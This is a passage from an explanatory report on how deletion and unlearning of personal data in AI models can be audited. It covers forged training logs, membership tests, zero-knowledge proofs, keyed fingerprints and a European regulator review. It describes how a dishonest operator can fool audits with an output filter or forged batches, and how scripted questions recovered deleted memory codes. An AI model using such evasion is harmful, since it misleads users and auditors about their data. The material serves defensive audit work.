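The limit also applies only to the kinds of fact and question in the test. *AfterDeleteBench* first included 50 profiles per set whose secrets were spread over several records, and none of its eight ways of asking recovered any of them. The researchers later stored codes as labeled parts with a rule for joining them, and the same kind of question recovered most of the codes.

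### Why inspecting the weights can't prove unlearning

If the operator trained a model on Ana's chats and says it has removed them, an auditor can't prove this from the weights, because training on different data can lead to the same weights. Each update averages the changes computed from the examples in a batch, and two batches can have nearly the same average. Suppose Ana's chat would change a certain weight by +3 and another person's chat would change it by +1. A batch of these two changes the weight by +2, and so does a batch of two other chats that would each change it by +2.

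*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) calls this kind of substitution forging. An operator goes through its training log, finds each batch that contained the deleted record and replaces it with one that has almost the same effect. The edited log describes a training run that never used the record but ends, within a small error, at the weights the operator already has. An auditor can't tell from the weights which run happened, and can't rely on the log either, because the operator has the genuine one and needs to change only a few entries.

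Forging may be much harder for a large language model, because a real substitute has to match on every weight at once and the experiments used models that were standard in 2021. But a proof has to rule out cheating, and neither the weights nor an ordinary log can do that.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning makes sense only as a property of the procedure. If a withdrawal counted as honored whenever the same weights could have arisen without Ana's chat, an operator could honor her request by doing nothing. An operator can therefore credibly claim, at most, that it followed a particular method under outside scrutiny.

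### Tests, audits and proofs for weights

A membership test is used to infer whether a text was in a model's training data, often by checking whether the model predicts the text unusually well. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) built an audit on this idea in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*. They trained small models on random selections of data, had each model unlearn its selection, and then used the resulting model to guess which data had been selected. If the guesses are right more often than chance would explain, the ε in the counterfactual standard's formula must be above a certain value.

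On a set of small pictures, when the researchers chose the forgotten pictures at random, the lower bounds on ε for three methods without a valid guarantee ranged from 79.5 to 142.5. Even an ε of 5 is hardly a restriction. The worst result came from a method whose mathematical guarantee holds only for simpler models than the one tested. Results also depended on the data. A form of gradient ascent that did badly on pictures did almost perfectly on text by Shakespeare, with a bound of 0.17.

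Two methods whose guarantees did apply passed the audit, but this is only weak evidence that they worked. For one of them, the audit gave a lower bound on ε of about zero even when the researchers chose settings that allowed an ε of 100,000. Either the method worked far better than its guarantee required, or the audit was too weak to detect the data's remaining influence. The audit also needs at least 60 rounds of training and unlearning, which is infeasible for a leading language model.

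A dishonest operator can defeat tests that check only a model's outputs. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) added a filter to an unchanged model. The filter detects the deleted records and answers as the model would for similar records it had never seen. In experiments with image classifiers, this and a related trick fooled output tests about 97% of the time. Their alternative test compares the internal activity of the original model with that of the supposedly unlearned one, and it rejected more than 99% of the fakes. But the auditor has to run both models, and the operator could submit one model for inspection and give users another.

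An honest operator may want to show evidence too, and Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose a way to measure it. For each text, the operator calculates

G = average over the tokens of [log p₀ − log p]

where p₀ is a token's probability under the original model and p its probability under the new one. If G is high for deleted texts and near zero for the rest, the operator can show that the change affected the right data. For methods that leave too small a difference, they add training that pushes G toward 6, which makes each deleted token about 400 times less likely on average.

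Such evidence can reveal the deletion. If the model reacts strangely to a passage about Ana, a stranger who tries that passage may realize that somebody asked to have it removed. None of the 11 unlearning methods they tested did well at forgetting, keeping other abilities, hiding the deletion and providing evidence all at once. Their remedy lets the original model draft each answer and rejects drafts that score too high on G. This hides the deletion much better, but it suppresses the data rather than removing it, because the operator still uses a model trained on that data.

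Cryptography can provide stronger evidence about the procedure. In a zero-knowledge proof, someone proves that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *zkUnlearner*, apply this to retraining:

1. The operator publishes a commitment to its training data, a kind of sealed envelope that hides the contents but prevents later changes.
2. When Ana withdraws consent, a hidden set of bits switches her records off, so that the proof doesn't reveal how many records the operator removed or which ones.
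3. The operator retrains the model and proves that the new weights came from the remaining data by the stated steps.

This wouldn't prevent forging by itself, because the operator could still choose batches that imitate the effect of Ana's chat, so Wang and colleagues have a verifiable random process choose them. Random selection doesn't help if the data contain a near copy of her chat, so the operator must also prove how similar the effects of other records are to the effect of her chat, and the system flags records that are too similar. A flagged record may belong to someone else, such as the colleague who described Ana's seizure, so the operator can't simply delete it.

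Such proofs require retraining and then a lot of extra computation, so they are far from practical for the largest models. *ZK-APEX* (2025) instead aims to prove approximate unlearning of personalized models.

| Check | What the auditor needs | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership test | The model's outputs, plus many training runs for a formal bound | That a method failed | A filter that fakes the outputs |
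| Comparison of internal activity | Both models, running under the auditor's control | That the model changed for the deleted records | A different model in actual use |
| Audited procedure | The operator's code, data and logs, preferably while the work is going on | That the operator followed its method | Anything the operator doesn't show |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A commitment to the data from before the deletion | That the new weights came from the stated data | Copies outside the committed data |

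An audited procedure seems the most realistic choice for most operators. An auditor could watch the operator remove a month's withdrawn chats from the training file, then confirm that the next training run uses the edited file.

### Keeping a record of a deleted fact

To stop Ana's diagnosis from returning, the operator has to keep some record of what it deleted, preferably one that nobody can read.

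A hash function turns text into a short string that can't be converted back. But an ordinary hash protects a diagnosis poorly, because a thief could hash the name of every known disease and look for a match. A keyed fingerprint, also called an HMAC, adds a secret key to the calculation, so a thief without the key can't test guesses. Before the assistant saves an entry, separate software computes the entry's fingerprint and blocks the entry if that fingerprint is on the list.

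The fingerprints in *AfterDeleteBench* took up only 32 bytes each and stopped the agent from saving any deleted code again. But a scripted series of questions still recovered 73.5% of the codes, because the filter checks only new entries, not old summaries. It also compares exact characters, so a fingerprint of "epilepsy" wouldn't block "Epilepsy" or "takes tablets for seizures". An operator could catch more wordings by translating health entries into standard diagnosis codes before computing the fingerprint, but a model would have to recognize the different wordings.

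Anyone who has the key can check whether epilepsy is on Ana's list, so the fingerprint is still information about her health. The operator should store the key separately from the list, use the list for nothing else, and delete the fingerprint if she wants the assistant to remember her epilepsy after all.

The operator may also need to prove later that it deleted a memory. *MemLineage* (2026) describes a log that software can add to but not change. Each deletion adds a signed note giving the original entry's number and the reason, and the original entry stays in the log. That entry is a hash, not the text of the memory, so it reveals little. But a reason such as "withdrew consent for epilepsy" could reveal a lot, so the operator should write only "consent withdrawn".

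*SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026), a memory system for agents, produces a receipt for each deletion. After every store reports that it has deleted its copy, the software searches them all again, and the receipt confirms the deletion only if no copy is found. The receipt doesn't cover backups or copies on other machines. Its seal also depends on the installation's key, so Ana couldn't verify it without help.

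A useful receipt would therefore list what the operator searched and what it left out. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats forgetting as verified only within stated boundaries.

### What users, auditors and regulators can check

Ana can look at her memory page, search her chat history and try a few questions in a new conversation. If her epilepsy turns up, she knows the deletion failed. If it doesn't, the deletion may still be incomplete, because much of the system is hidden from her. Ding and colleagues found that the official documentation of current assistants explains the memory controls but gives less information about where derived memories came from or whether a deletion reaches every part of the product.

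In Europe she can also request a copy of her data after the deletion. This checks more than asking the assistant does, because the operator has to search its own systems, though she has to rely on it to search them properly. She could also tell the assistant an invented code, delete it and ask for it a week later. Nobody could guess the code, so she wouldn't need a matched agent, and a correct answer would prove that something had survived. A failure to answer would be much weaker evidence that her diagnosis was gone, since a code is easier to delete.

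An outside auditor with access to the operator's systems could do the same with hundreds of test accounts and matched controls. The auditor could also search the databases directly, restore an old backup to see whether the deletions still apply, and compare the list of withdrawals with the next training file. These checks show how well the process works, but the auditor could look up Ana's own deletion only if the operator had kept a record of it.

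Under the GDPR, an organization has to be able to demonstrate that it complies, so it can't simply leave Ana to prove that it still has her data. A regulator can demand evidence, order the organization to erase data, and fine it up to 20 million euros or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Regulators often rely on what organizations tell them. In 2025, 32 European data protection authorities reviewed how organizations handle erasure requests. The European Data Protection Board's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) reports the results, which draw on questionnaires from 764 organizations. Almost two-thirds of the authorities rated compliance as "average". Seventeen were concerned that organizations' internal procedures for handling requests were missing, incomplete or outdated. Some organizations thought that letting people delete an account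 was enough, even though they kept the data in their internal systems.

Half of the authorities raised concerns about backups. Many organizations had no specific procedure for them and waited for old backups to expire or for new ones to overwrite them. The EDPB accepts that changing a backup may not always be advisable, but says organizations should then keep track of erasure requests and apply them again to a restored system. It also recommends that they verify each erasure and be able to demonstrate it. The good practices it found included software that automatically records a deletion as proof, and fake requests to test whether staff follow the procedure.

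The review probably makes compliance look better than it is. The authorities contacted 7,943 organizations, and in many countries answering was voluntary, so organizations with poor procedures had good reason not to reply. More than half of the answers came from public bodies, and most organizations had received no erasure requests in the previous two years. The questionnaire mainly recorded what organizations said they did. Some authorities also asked to see internal documents, but only nine conducted formal investigations. The review also wasn't designed to test AI memory.

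Several authorities also reported that they often act because someone has complained. That works when a company ignores a request, as a Dutch recruitment firm did before it was fined 6,000 euros. But if an assistant kept Ana's diagnosis and never mentioned it, she would have no reason to complain. Regulators could find such cases by opening test accounts, giving the assistant invented facts, withdrawing consent and then demanding access to the operator's storage.
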